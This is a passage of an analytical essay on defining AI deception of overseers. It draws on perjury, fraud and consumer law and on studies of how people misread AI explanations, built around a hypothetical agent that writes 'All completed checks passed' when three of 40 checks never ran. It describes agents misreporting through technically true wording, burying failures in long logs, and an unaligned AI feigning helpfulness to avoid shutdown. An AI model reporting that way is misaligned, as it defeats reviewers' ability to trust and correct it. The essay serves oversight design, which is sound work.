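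A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed it in *Bronston v. United States* (1973). The perjury statute punishes witnesses who state something they do not believe, and the Court refused to extend it to witnesses who only imply something they do not believe. The Court accepted that someone in casual conversation might reasonably have taken Bronston to mean that he never had a personal account. But it said the lawyer was responsible for noticing that the answer did not fit the question, and that one more question would have solved the problem.

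The government argued that answers like Bronston's are especially likely to mislead. The Court replied that they mislead only if the questioner notices that the answer doesn't fit and assumes there was a reason for it. A questioner who notices this much should ask again. The reviewer, by contrast, was misled because she didn't notice the word "completed". If she had noticed it, she would probably have asked about the other checks. The Court's reply therefore applies less well to her than to the lawyer.

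Green (2001), in *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying*, connects the perjury rule, which requires a literally false assertion, to a common moral view that misleading people is less wrong than lying to them, other things being equal. But criminal law doesn't always follow this view. Mail fraud, securities fraud and obtaining property by false pretences require only deceptive words or conduct.

Alexander and Sherwin (2003), in *Deception in Morality and Law*, describe Green's explanation of the moral difference between lying and misleading. A liar gives the listener a kind of personal guarantee that the statement is true, whereas someone who merely misleads does not, and the listener contributes to the mistake by drawing an inference without asking about it. On this view, the agent guaranteed only that the completed checks had passed, and the reviewer inferred the rest.

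Alexander and Sherwin answer that a liar's victim draws inferences too. A reviewer who reads the lie "All 40 checks passed" has to infer which 40 checks the agent means and that it is reporting on the model in front of her. If drawing an inference made her responsible for her false belief, she would be responsible for believing lies as well. This seems right, but it applies only to listeners who use what they call "generally understood rules of inference". A reviewer who reads "3 did not run" and concludes that everything ran has not used any such rule, so she has a much weaker complaint.

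English criminal law once expected listeners to do far more to protect themselves from deception. Early on, it punished only certain frauds, such as the use of false weights, that threatened the public or that careful people could not avoid. As late as 1703, a judge said that "we are not to indict one for making a fool of another". Simply lying to obtain property became a crime only in the middle of that century. The modern law of deceit treats half-truths and intentional ambiguities like false statements. Alexander and Sherwin suggest that perjury may deserve a narrower rule than deceit because lawyers have a formal opportunity to cross-examine witnesses.

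### Misleading truths

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) think people are too lenient about misleading truths. They use "paltering" for statements that are meant to mislead, and do mislead, without being literally false. One of the two, a tournament bridge player, could tell people that he reached the finals of the World Pairs Championship without mentioning that a tenth of the pairs reach the finals or that he often does worse.

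Schauer and Zeckhauser argue that a palter can do as much harm as a lie and is safer for the person who tells it. Someone caught paltering can claim that the listener misunderstood. People have more reason to palter because palters are harder to identify and punish than lies. Schauer and Zeckhauser conjecture that palters do more total harm than lies.

The philosopher Jennifer Saul has argued that misleading people is generally no better than lying to them. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill a guest with a severe peanut allergy cooks her meal with peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. It would be odd to think better of him for avoiding a lie.

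These arguments are about people who mean to mislead. Schauer and Zeckhauser expressly set aside those who mislead by accident, so the drafter of a belief-induction rule cannot simply adopt their moral conclusion. Their point about incentives still applies. Suppose a developer's training rewards approvals and penalises false statements but not misleading ones. The agent could learn to write "All completed checks passed" instead of "All checks passed", without anyone having planned it. The new sentence would pass every fact check and might mislead nearly as many reviewers.

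### An overseer who can ask

A reviewer who can question the agent has some of the lawyer's advantages. Suppose she asks, "Did all 40 checks pass?" and it answers, "All completed checks passed." The answer does not address her question, so by the reasoning in *Bronston* she has good reason to ask again. The agent's evasion is still worth recording, but it seems fair to expect her to follow up on it.

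The reviewer has no such advantage if the answer appears complete. The judge at Bronston's trial gave the jury the example of a person who enters a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The judge called this answer "technically true", since anyone who went in 50 times also went in five times. The Supreme Court doubted that it was even technically true, and pointed out that nothing in the answer would alert the questioner. Similarly, if the reviewer asks how many checks the agent skipped and it answers "one" when it skipped three, she has no reason to ask about the other two.

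A written report is even less like cross-examination, because the agent decides what to include before anyone has asked a question. The Supreme Court recognised this difference in a footnote, quoting a legal commentary on why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about statements that are true but misleading. In fraud, the speaker usually "selects and arranges the representations", whereas in court the lawyers and the judge largely control what information comes out. The fraud approach therefore suits reports better, while *Bronston* suits live questioning, provided that the answer visibly leaves something out and asking another question would take little effort.

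Even in live questioning, a drafter has less reason to be lenient towards an AI agent than towards a witness. The Court was interpreting a criminal statute that carries up to five years in prison, and it worried that harsh rules would discourage people from testifying. An agent will not refuse to file its report for fear of prosecution, and a finding against it may lead only to retraining.

Asking about everything that looks suspicious might also be practical for an overseer. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a society in which 5% of messages are palters. A recipient who screens out every possible palter would also reject 10% of the truthful messages, or 9.5 out of every 100 messages received. At the same rates, an overseer who asked about suspicious messages instead of rejecting them would query 14.5 in every 100, or about nine a day if she handles 60 reports. At two minutes each, that would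 take less than 20 minutes.

The calculation assumes that every misleading message looks suspicious to her. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at recognising which AI outputs to doubt.

### Two experiments on how people read AI

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell from a language model's explanation when its answer is wrong. They recruited 301 people in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers. Participants had to use what the model wrote to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

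In the first experiment, 122 of the participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model and task | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
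| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal numbers therefore contained useful information about their mistakes that was missing from their explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the models too much.

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model claimed to be. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The wording strongly affected trust, which was lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure", and highest for "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a model that states its confidence accurately by keeping only the responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's actual confidence. In this simulation, readers' judgments were better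 calibrated, and readers were better at picking out wrong answers.

Most of these participants judged trivia and exam questions without specialist knowledge, whereas a reviewer has more expertise and can open a log. The wording result still matters to a drafter because it shows that a few words can correct some misreadings.

Overseers sometimes inspect a model's chain of thought to find out how it reached its answer, which is a harder reading task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in such reasoning influenced later ones.

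Researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school maths problems. They then deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again, with random variation turned off. If the new sentence meant something different, the deleted one had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions by picking the influential sentence from four options. Participants even saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential one.

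On average, participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%, and none reached 50%. Having a technical background, using AI often or spending longer on a question made no significant difference. Participants got 38% right on text from DeepSeek-R1 and 21% on text from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

One problem involved a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The sentence that made the difference to the later sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters," was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader would naturally look for the earlier sentence that gave the distance, which was also among the options.

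Participants also tended to make the same mistakes. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was wrong on about 15 of those questions.

The study suggests that a developer cannot prevent this kind of misreading just by hiring better-educated reviewers, though it covered only simple maths and two models, and each question was about a single influence. It does not show that the reasoning texts were deceptive, because they contained no claims that one sentence had influenced another.

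Neither experiment seems to have been replicated with people reading the output of 2026 models. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) updates only the results about the models themselves. It finds that scores for models' own confidence cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions, similar to those Steyvers and colleagues measured. It does not show whether newer models communicate that confidence to readers any better.

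### How definitions treat a misreading

If a rule counts an output as deceptive whenever it helps cause a false belief, all four kinds of misreading qualify as deception. Under such a rule, the agent could report the three skipped checks plainly and still have deceived a reviewer who skimmed the report.

Kenton and colleagues avoid this in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) with a definition that also comes from research on animal signals. It requires the receiver to respond in a way that would be appropriate if the signal meant something that is false. Approving the release is not an appropriate response to "3 did not run", so the reviewer who skimmed falls outside the definition. Chen and colleagues' definition could include her because it has no condition on how she formed her belief.

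The difficulty is deciding what an output means. Taken literally, "All completed checks passed" doesn't cover checks that did not complete. But suppose the agent used the sentence in its last 50 reports, and all 40 checks had run each time. Reviewers would have good reason to take it to mean that every check had run and passed. A tribunal using this definition should consider how the agent has used the sentence before, as well as its literal meaning.

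Thormann's definition of strategic deception excludes misreadings in another way, by leaving out mistaken inferences that the system's behaviour did not function to cause. The system must have something like a desire for the reader to hold the false belief, and something like a belief that its behaviour will produce it. In one of his examples, a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user so and links to a forum post as evidence. The model misleads the user, but only by passing on its own mistake.

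This exclusion would clear the agent in the changed case if it had no aim concerning the reviewer's beliefs. It would also clear an agent that used the phrase out of habit. Suppose summaries with the word "completed" won more approvals in training because reviewers misread them, and the agent now uses the word in every report. Thormann would compare this to an opossum that plays dead by reflex. Thormann also discusses a broader definition by the philosopher Leonard Dung, which covers behaviour that occurs because the false beliefs it causes help the system achieve its goals, even if the system doesn't track what anyone believes. The habit would probably meet that definition if winning approvals counts as one of the agent's goals.

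Thormann draws the line there because a system that tracks its readers' beliefs can adjust its output to each of them, which makes it more dangerous than one that repeats a phrase. But an overseer would have to look inside the system to tell which kind it was, and the repeated phrase could mislead hundreds of reviewers before anyone had looked.

### Misreadings that were predictable and easy to prevent

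A rule could fall between counting every misreading and counting only those that served the system's aims. It would count a misreading if it was predictable and the agent could easily have prevented it by wording the output better. The tendency test already covers predictability.

The rule resembles the legal idea of negligence. In *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, Shiffrin (2019) notes that the law often recognises negligent deception, and she urges philosophers to do the same. She thinks this raises the question of when a relationship makes one party responsible for what another believes. The relationship between a reviewer and an agent whose task is to report test results to them is a fairly clear example, although the developer would be the one actually responsible. A stranger who happened to see the report would have a weaker claim.

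A misreading should count as "predictable" if a test on suitable readers would have shown it, since nobody knows whether the agent can foresee anything. Relying on a judge's sense of what a phrase implies would be risky. López (2023), in *The Whole Truth?*, concludes that we need to understand linguistic interpretation better before we can be certain of a wider perjury law's effects. A developer can avoid some of that uncertainty by testing its agent's usual phrases on its own reviewers.

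Suppose it gives three versions of the summary to separate groups of 100 reviewers, who have the usual eight minutes.

| Summary | Believe all 40 passed | Believe three failed |
|---|---|---|
| "All completed checks passed" | 36 | 0 |
| "All completed checks passed (37 of 40)" | 9 | 6 |
| "Thirty-seven of 40 checks passed and three did not run" | 7 | 1 |

These invented figures would satisfy both conditions. More than a third of reviewers misread the original sentence, and adding six words reduces the number with either false belief from 36 to 8. The agent's summary would therefore count as deceptive, even though it was true. If only four reviewers in 100 had misread it, the tribunal should treat the mistake as the reviewer's own.

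The last column is there because a correction can create a new error. Adding "(37 of 40)" fixes most of the original misreading but leads six people to think that three checks failed. A tribunal should compare total mistakes, weighted by seriousness. It should also be wary of demanding longer explanations, since Steyvers and colleagues found that they can raise confidence without improving judgment.

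One objection is that almost any misreading looks preventable in hindsight. Once a tribunal knows that the reviewer overlooked "completed", it can always think of a sentence that would have helped her. The tribunal can address this by testing the alternative on people who do not know what went wrong, and by counting only facts that the agent had when it wrote the summary. The agent could have mentioned the three skipped checks, since its log listed them, but it could not have corrected a private misunderstanding, such as a reviewer's belief that "check" meant a group of ten tests.

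The table compares the middle rule with the definition from Kenton and colleagues for the different kinds of output.

| Output | Kenton and colleagues | Middle rule |
|---|---|---|
| "37 of 40 checks passed and 3 did not run", skimmed | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| "All checks passed" | Depends on what "all" means | Deceptive if enough reviewers take it to mean 40 |
| "All completed checks passed" | Depends on whether its meaning includes what it implies | Deceptive on the figures above |
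| "Exited with code 0", read by a director | Not deceptive if engineers' usage sets the meaning | Deceptive if the agent was reporting to directors |

For the technical report, the intended audience matters more than the wording. The director's mistake was hard to predict if the agent wrote the report for engineers, who can read an exit code, and someone later forwarded it to the director. But if the agent's instructions named the director as a reader, one plain sentence would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

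The middle rule gives a less comfortable answer for the chain of thought, which is that the model has not deceived its overseer by producing text that she finds misleadingly easy to follow. Levy and colleagues showed that people misread reasoning texts in predictable ways, but nobody has found a simple change of wording that prevents it, and a notice that the text may not reflect how the model works would be only a general warning. The misreading therefore fails the second condition. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating such texts instead of taking them at face value. An evaluator who wants to know whether a sentence mattered can delete it and run the model again, as they did.

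## When the overseer ignored available evidence

In the original case, the evidence was easy to interpret. The summary read "All checks passed", but the attached log showed that the agent had skipped three of the 40 checks, and the reviewer never opened it. Anyone defending the agent will argue that nobody can deceive a person about information she was given.

### Observed and observable facts

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) gives a mathematical proof of a version of that argument. It defines when one player in a game has an incentive to deceive another, and shows that no player can have such an incentive about a fact that the other player observes.

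Their running example is a game about shutting down an AI. The AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with the human's preferences, and only the AI knows which. It chooses whether to help, and the human then decides whether to shut it down. The AI gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if it doesn't. It also gains a point for behaving according to its type and loses one for behaving against it. Suppose the human shuts down any AI that does not help. An unaligned AI then scores 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing, so it helps. Both types therefore help, and the human leaves them running.

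On the paper's definition, the AI has an incentive to signal a fact to the human if:

1. it has an incentive to influence the human's decision; and
2. it would have no such incentive if the human observed the fact.

An AI has an incentive to deceive only if it has an incentive to signal and the human would have acted differently after observing the fact. Both conditions hold in the game, because a human who could see the AI's type would shut down an unaligned AI regardless of what it did.

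If the human can already see the AI's type, condition 2 describes the game they are playing, so it contradicts condition 1. The AI then has no incentive to signal its type, and so none to deceive the human about it.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. For Ward and colleagues, a player observes whatever information is available at the time of the decision, and players respond optimally to what they observe. On a literal reading, the reviewer observed the log as soon as it arrived. But a real reviewer has to spend time learning what a log contains, and the game leaves that out. A more realistic model would also have her decide whether to open the log. If she leaves it closed, she does not observe the skipped checks when she approves the release, and the theorem does not apply.

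We can also use the model to judge whether leaving the log closed was sensible. Suppose that delaying a release that had passed every check would be as bad for the company as losing eight hours of her time, and that approving one with checks missing would be 19 times as bad, or 152 hours. After reading the summary, her credence that all 40 checks passed is 0.97. If she approves without looking, the expected loss is 0.03 × 152, or about four and a half hours. The log takes 20 minutes to read, so she should open it unless her credence is above about 0.998. Reading a 10,000-page log at a minute a page would take 167 hours, so she would be right to leave it closed.

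She would hold the same false belief in both cases. A tribunal can use the calculation to determine how careless she was, but it still needs a rule about whether carelessness matters.

### Carelessness in the law of deceit

Courts have dealt with people who didn't read papers available to them for well over a century. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), an English solicitor advertised for a partner who would also buy his house. Hurd answered, and the solicitor told him that the practice earned about £300 a year. The solicitor produced summaries that showed about £200 and said that other papers in the office accounted for the rest. They did not, but Hurd didn't look at them. He agreed to buy the house and paid a deposit, then discovered the truth and refused to complete the purchase.

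The trial judge thought Hurd could not have relied on the figure, since he had passed up the chance to check it. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Sir George Jessel held that a false statement keeps its effect even if the person who received it was negligent. He compared Hurd to investors who believe a prospectus that misdescribes certain contracts, even though it tells them where to inspect those contracts.

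This case is very close to the forty checks because it also involves a summary and unread supporting papers. Hurd had not alleged that Redgrave knew the figure was false, so he could not recover damages for deceit, but he could still get out of the purchase. The court therefore protected a careless reader without finding any intent to deceive, and a belief-induction rule would do the same.

English courts have kept to the view that foolish or unreasonable reliance is no defence to deceit. In *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, Gergen quotes a 2006 judgment in which the court treated this rule as well established.

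Most American courts have asked for slightly more. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Field v. Mans* (1995), William and Norinne Field had sold land to a company that Philip Mans controlled, and Mans had guaranteed $187,500 of the price. The whole balance would fall due if the company transferred the land without the Fields' consent. The company transferred it without their consent in October 1987. The next day, Mans wrote to ask the Fields to waive that clause, but he didn't mention the transfer. They could have found it at the registry of deeds, but they learned of it only in 1991, after Mans had filed for bankruptcy. The lower courts let him escape the debt on the ground that a reasonable person would have checked the registry.

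The Supreme Court held that this standard was too demanding. The Fields' reliance only had to be "justifiable", which depends on a person's own knowledge and abilities and usually involves no duty to investigate. By the Court's count, 46 states had settled the question by late 1978. Five required reasonable reliance, five required only actual reliance, and 36 used an intermediate standard like justifiable reliance.

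According to a leading treatise the Court quoted, people must investigate for themselves if a "cursory glance" would show the truth to someone with their knowledge and intelligence, or if they have discovered something that should warn them of deception. Unreasonableness also matters as evidence, because the less sensible it was to trust a statement, the more a court may doubt that the person trusted it at all.

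If the log were a single page with three entries in red, the reviewer would see the skipped checks at a glance. Reading forty entries at 30 seconds each takes 20 minutes, which is much more than a glance. She would have had a warning if she had caught this agent leaving out skipped checks last month. The standard depends on the person being deceived, and an engineer can see more at a glance than a company director can, so her training counts against her.

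### Ten thousand documents

In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Paragon Metals Holdings LLC v. Smith* (2026), a group of investors had paid $100 million for a maker of car parts after receiving over 10,000 documents and spending $1 million on expert advisers. The seller, Michael Smith, warranted in the contract that he knew of no plans by his largest customers to buy less, but one of them had sent him a letter announcing a large cut in its purchases.

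The investors missed several signs of this. A draft document contained a crossed-out line about the letter, but they accepted Smith's false explanation and never asked to see the letter. When they met the customer, they asked only whether business was still good. About a month before the deal closed, Smith removed the letter from the attachments of an email that referred to it, then sent the email to the investors, who didn't read it.

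The trial judge found that Smith had intended to defraud the investors, but ruled against the investors because they had been "willfully blind". In July 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision. Willful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The investors' trust in Smith was "perhaps naïve", but they had not taken steps to avoid the truth. According to the court, reliance stops being justified somewhere between negligence and actual knowledge.

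A reviewer would have difficulty relying on this decision. The contract recorded that the investors had investigated the company to their own satisfaction, and the court held that this did not oblige them to investigate well, but the reviewer's job is to check. Smith also hid the letter, whereas the agent attached its log. Still, the decision is good evidence that giving people access to documents is different from telling them what the documents contain.

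New York law requires much more of the person who was misled. Under a 2015 decision excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest, people who have the means to learn the truth using ordinary intelligence must use them, unless the facts are peculiarly within the other side's knowledge. Someone who has had hints that a statement is false must inquire further. The reviewer would probably lose under this rule, because she could have learned the facts from the log.

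### Gergen's case against reasonable reliance

Gergen thinks American courts came to require reasonable reliance by accident. Under the older law, a victim's foolishness did not matter if the liar had intended that victim to act on the lie. Gergen illustrates this with the case of Albert Hyma, a history professor in Michigan who believed that the Reverend Lillian Lee could speak to the dead. Following advice she said came from God and the spirits, he kept his shares in a failing paint company, drilled for oil on his land, and mortgaged his house to send money to a stranger who claimed to be in a Mexican prison. He lost money on all three. A judge dismissed his claim because he was an intelligent man who had acted "with his eyes open", but the Michigan Supreme Court reinstated it in 1953.

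In the mid-twentieth century, reformers weakened the requirement of intention in fraud law so that fraudsters would be liable to predictable victims as well as intended ones. Courts already had rules about which statements people could justifiably rely on, and these mostly excluded statements, such as ordinary sales talk, that a speaker would not expect anyone to act on. Once the intention requirement was weakened, these rules lost their purpose, and later judges took "justifiable" to mean "reasonable". In 2002, Pennsylvania's highest court ruled against a woman who had been 17 when a 45-year-old man gave her a fake engagement ring and told her it was a diamond worth $21,000. The court ruled against her because she could have had the ring appraised.

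Gergen's main objection is that the rule rewards fraudsters for choosing gullible victims and for designing frauds that a court will think nobody should have believed. He accepts that the rule lets judges dismiss weak claims before the parties spend money collecting evidence. He also accepts that frauds of this kind tend to cost society little, since the victims could have protected themselves with little effort.

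A drafter cannot simply adopt Gergen's solution of asking again what the speaker intended, but the objection about incentives does not depend on intention. If training penalises an agent when it is found to have deceived, and a reviewer's carelessness prevents that finding, the training will favour giving false summaries to the reviewers who check least.

The point about low costs is less persuasive for AI oversight. Gergen's careless victims mostly lose their own money, but if the reviewer releases an unsafe model, the harm falls on other people, who could not have checked the log themselves. That is a reason to hold the reviewer responsible for her carelessness, but not to excuse the agent.

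### A chatbot and three product labels

Consumers have often had no duty to compare a company's statements with each other. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a traveller that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although another page of the airline's website gave the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia held that he did not have to check one part of the website against another.

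The traveller had no reason to think the page was more reliable than the chatbot, but the reviewer knows that the log is the record and that the summary only describes it. She is more like a shopper who reads the front of a packet and not the ingredients on the back.

The federal appeals court for the western United States has decided several cases about such shoppers. In *Williams v. Gerber* (2008), the front of a children's snack package showed fruits that the snack did not contain. The court held that reasonable shoppers need not look for the truth in small print on the side. In *McGinity v. Procter & Gamble* (2023), the court found the words "Nature Fusion" on a shampoo bottle ambiguous and held that a shopper who wondered what they meant could read the back. *Whiteside v. Kimberly-Clark* (2024) concerned baby wipes labeled "plant-based" on the front. The court confirmed that the back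 label counts only if the front is ambiguous, but it rejected the claim for packets whose front had an asterisk and a qualification.

| Summary | Closest case | Does the log count in the agent's favour? |
|---|---|---|
| "All 40 checks passed" | *Williams* | No |
| "All checks passed" | *McGinity*, if "all" is ambiguous | Yes |
| "All checks passed*", with "*of those that ran" directly below | *Whiteside*, the packets with an asterisk | Yes |

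The middle row is a problem because an agent could avoid a finding of deception by being vague, in this case by leaving out the number 40. The FTC's approach to ambiguous claims gives the opposite result by holding the seller responsible for any reasonable meaning that is false. That rule is better for reports, since the agent chooses the words and could easily have added a number.

### What the overseer knew

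If the reviewer had opened the log, seen the three skipped checks and approved the release anyway, her approval would be good evidence that the skipped checks did not matter to her decision. That would be a different reason to reject a claim of deception. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a case about the US statute on false claims for government money. It said that if the government pays a claim in full despite actually knowing that the claimant broke a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

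This reasoning depends on what the overseer actually knew. A log she never opened is not evidence of what she would have tolerated. Her past approvals may be, but a tribunal should ask why she gave them, since a reviewer under deadline pressure may have approved a release even though she thought the missing checks were important.

If governments agree on red lines for AI, the overseer who ignored the log could be a state. Under Article 48 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if it was mistaken about a fact essential to that consent. But it loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the mistake, or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible mistake. Article 49, which covers consent that another state obtained by fraud, contains no such exception.

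The exception follows the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Temple of Preah Vihear* (1962). Cambodia and Thailand both claimed a temple near their border. A map drawn by French officers placed it in Cambodia, and Thailand, then called Siam, received the map in 1908 and did not object for many years. The Court refused to let Thailand argue that it had accepted the map by mistake, saying that a party cannot plead an error if it contributed to the error, could have avoided it, or was on notice of it.

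Article 48 leaves out an exception for errors that a state "could have avoided", and a rule on AI deception should leave it out too. Nearly every overseer who has a log could have avoided the mistake, so the exception would be a complete defence in nearly all of those cases.

*Redgrave* is a closer comparison than Article 48, because the reviewer's mistake came from the agent's report, and in *Redgrave* too one side made a false statement and no one had alleged intent. Article 48, unlike the article on fraud, resembles a belief-induction rule in ignoring intent, but it can apply when nobody made a false statement and the states shared a mistaken assumption. A drafter can still borrow the idea of notice from Article 48, but should require a specific sign of trouble, since every overseer knows in general that AI systems make mistakes.

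### Looking without finding

All these rules assume that an overseer who looks at the evidence will find the truth. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes this less likely. Even an overseer who opens the log may only skim it if they already believe that everything passed.

Even serious checking can fail. The students who tested programs for Wen and colleagues still approved nearly half of the trained model's incorrect ones. The reviewer's task was easier than theirs because the reviewer had a log that contained the answer. But the students' result is a reason not to assume that available evidence will correct a false belief.

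In the invented experiment with 80 reviewers, 17 of those who saw the false summary opened the log, and two of those 17 (about 12%) still believed that all the checks had passed. That share would probably rise if the log were longer or the reviewers had less time.

A reviewer who handles 60 reports a day, each with a log that takes 20 minutes to read, would need 20 hours to read all the logs. She has to leave most of them unread, so an agent's developer should not be able to blame her in each individual case for not reading the log.

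### Two bad sets of incentives

Treating available evidence as a complete defence would reward agents for burying the truth. An agent could write "All checks passed" and mention the three skipped checks on page 212 of a 300-page log. If training rewarded approvals and penalised false summaries only when the log didn't correct them, an agent could easily score well by writing longer logs. Gergen quotes a judge who warned in 1927 that clever drafting would always keep up with what wrongdoers wanted from it. Training could produce the same kind of evasion without anyone designing it.

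The defence would also make readers do work that the agent should do. The agent already has the information about the skipped checks and can tell the reviewer in a few words. She and every other reader of the report each need 20 minutes to find it.

Allowing no defence at all when an overseer ignored available evidence would give overseers a reason not to look. Suppose a contract entitles an outside evaluator to compensation whenever an agent deceives it. The evaluator could save time by never opening logs, then claim compensation whenever a summary turned out to be false. A state that wanted to abandon an agreement on AI could leave its rival's logs unread until it needed a breach to complain about.

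The Delaware test for wilful blindness would cover an evaluator that suspected a particular report and deliberately avoided the log. It might not cover one that never opened any logs, because that evaluator would not have suspected any particular report. A clause should therefore treat a policy of not opening logs as a deliberate step to avoid the truth, unless the overseer's workload makes the policy unavoidable.

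Overseers can discourage false summaries without reading every log. Suppose an agent's training gives it one point when a reviewer approves a false summary and takes away nine when she catches one. If she opens one log in ten at random and always notices skipped checks in the logs she opens, a false summary earns on average 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points. If she opens more, false summaries lose points on average. With 60 reports a day, one in ten means six logs and two hours of reading. A rule with no defence would give the company less reason to set aside those two hours.

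### Notice and the time needed to check

A better rule would excuse the agent only if the overseer ignored evidence that she had reason to consult and time to find. How much reason she needs should depend on how long the evidence takes to read. If it is a single page, her job of checking is reason enough. For anything longer, she should have had either a specific sign that this report might be wrong, or instructions to read the log and enough time to follow them.

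| What the reviewer had | Time needed to find the skipped checks | Reason to look | Is the agent excused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-page log with the skips in red | Under a minute | Her job | Yes |
| The 40-entry log and 8 minutes for the report | 20 minutes | Her job | No |
| The same log, with 40 minutes and instructions to read it | 20 minutes | The instructions | Yes |
| 10,000 pages | 167 hours | Her job | No |
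| 10,000 pages and a summary that ends "for checks not run, see page 6,212" | About a minute | The page reference | Yes |
| 10,000 pages and a colleague's warning that some checks are missing | 167 hours to read, a minute to ask the agent | The warning | Only if she could have asked and would have received a true answer |

The reviewer with 40 minutes is the least comfortable case, because the agent wrote the same false sentence to her as to her busier colleague. But she had time to read the log and had been told to, so her failure to read it explains much of her mistake. The developer could still correct the agent under a separate rule against inaccurate reports.

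With 10,000 pages and no warning, the overseer would gain little by checking a sample. If the three skipped checks appear on three different pages and she reads 40 pages at random, her chance of finding at least one is about 1.2%. A search tool would help only if she thought to search for a word used in the log. For example, a search for "skipped" would miss checks that the agent had recorded as "deferred".

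As with misreadings, a tribunal should guard against hindsight by timing how long people with the same files and tools take to find the evidence when they don't know what is missing. It should time them on all the files together. Otherwise, an agent could split a long log into 200 single pages and claim that the reviewer could have read any of them at a glance.

For an automated monitor, it would be better to measure how often it finds the evidence than how long it takes to read. A monitor may be able to process 10,000 pages in minutes, so judged by reading time, it should have found almost anything, and the agent would nearly always escape a finding. Measuring detection means running the same version of the monitor on logs as long as the agent's and counting how often it finds three skipped checks. If it finds them in 48 of 50 runs when the log is one page long, but in only 5 of 50 when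 the log is 10,000 pages long, the longer log should not excuse the agent.
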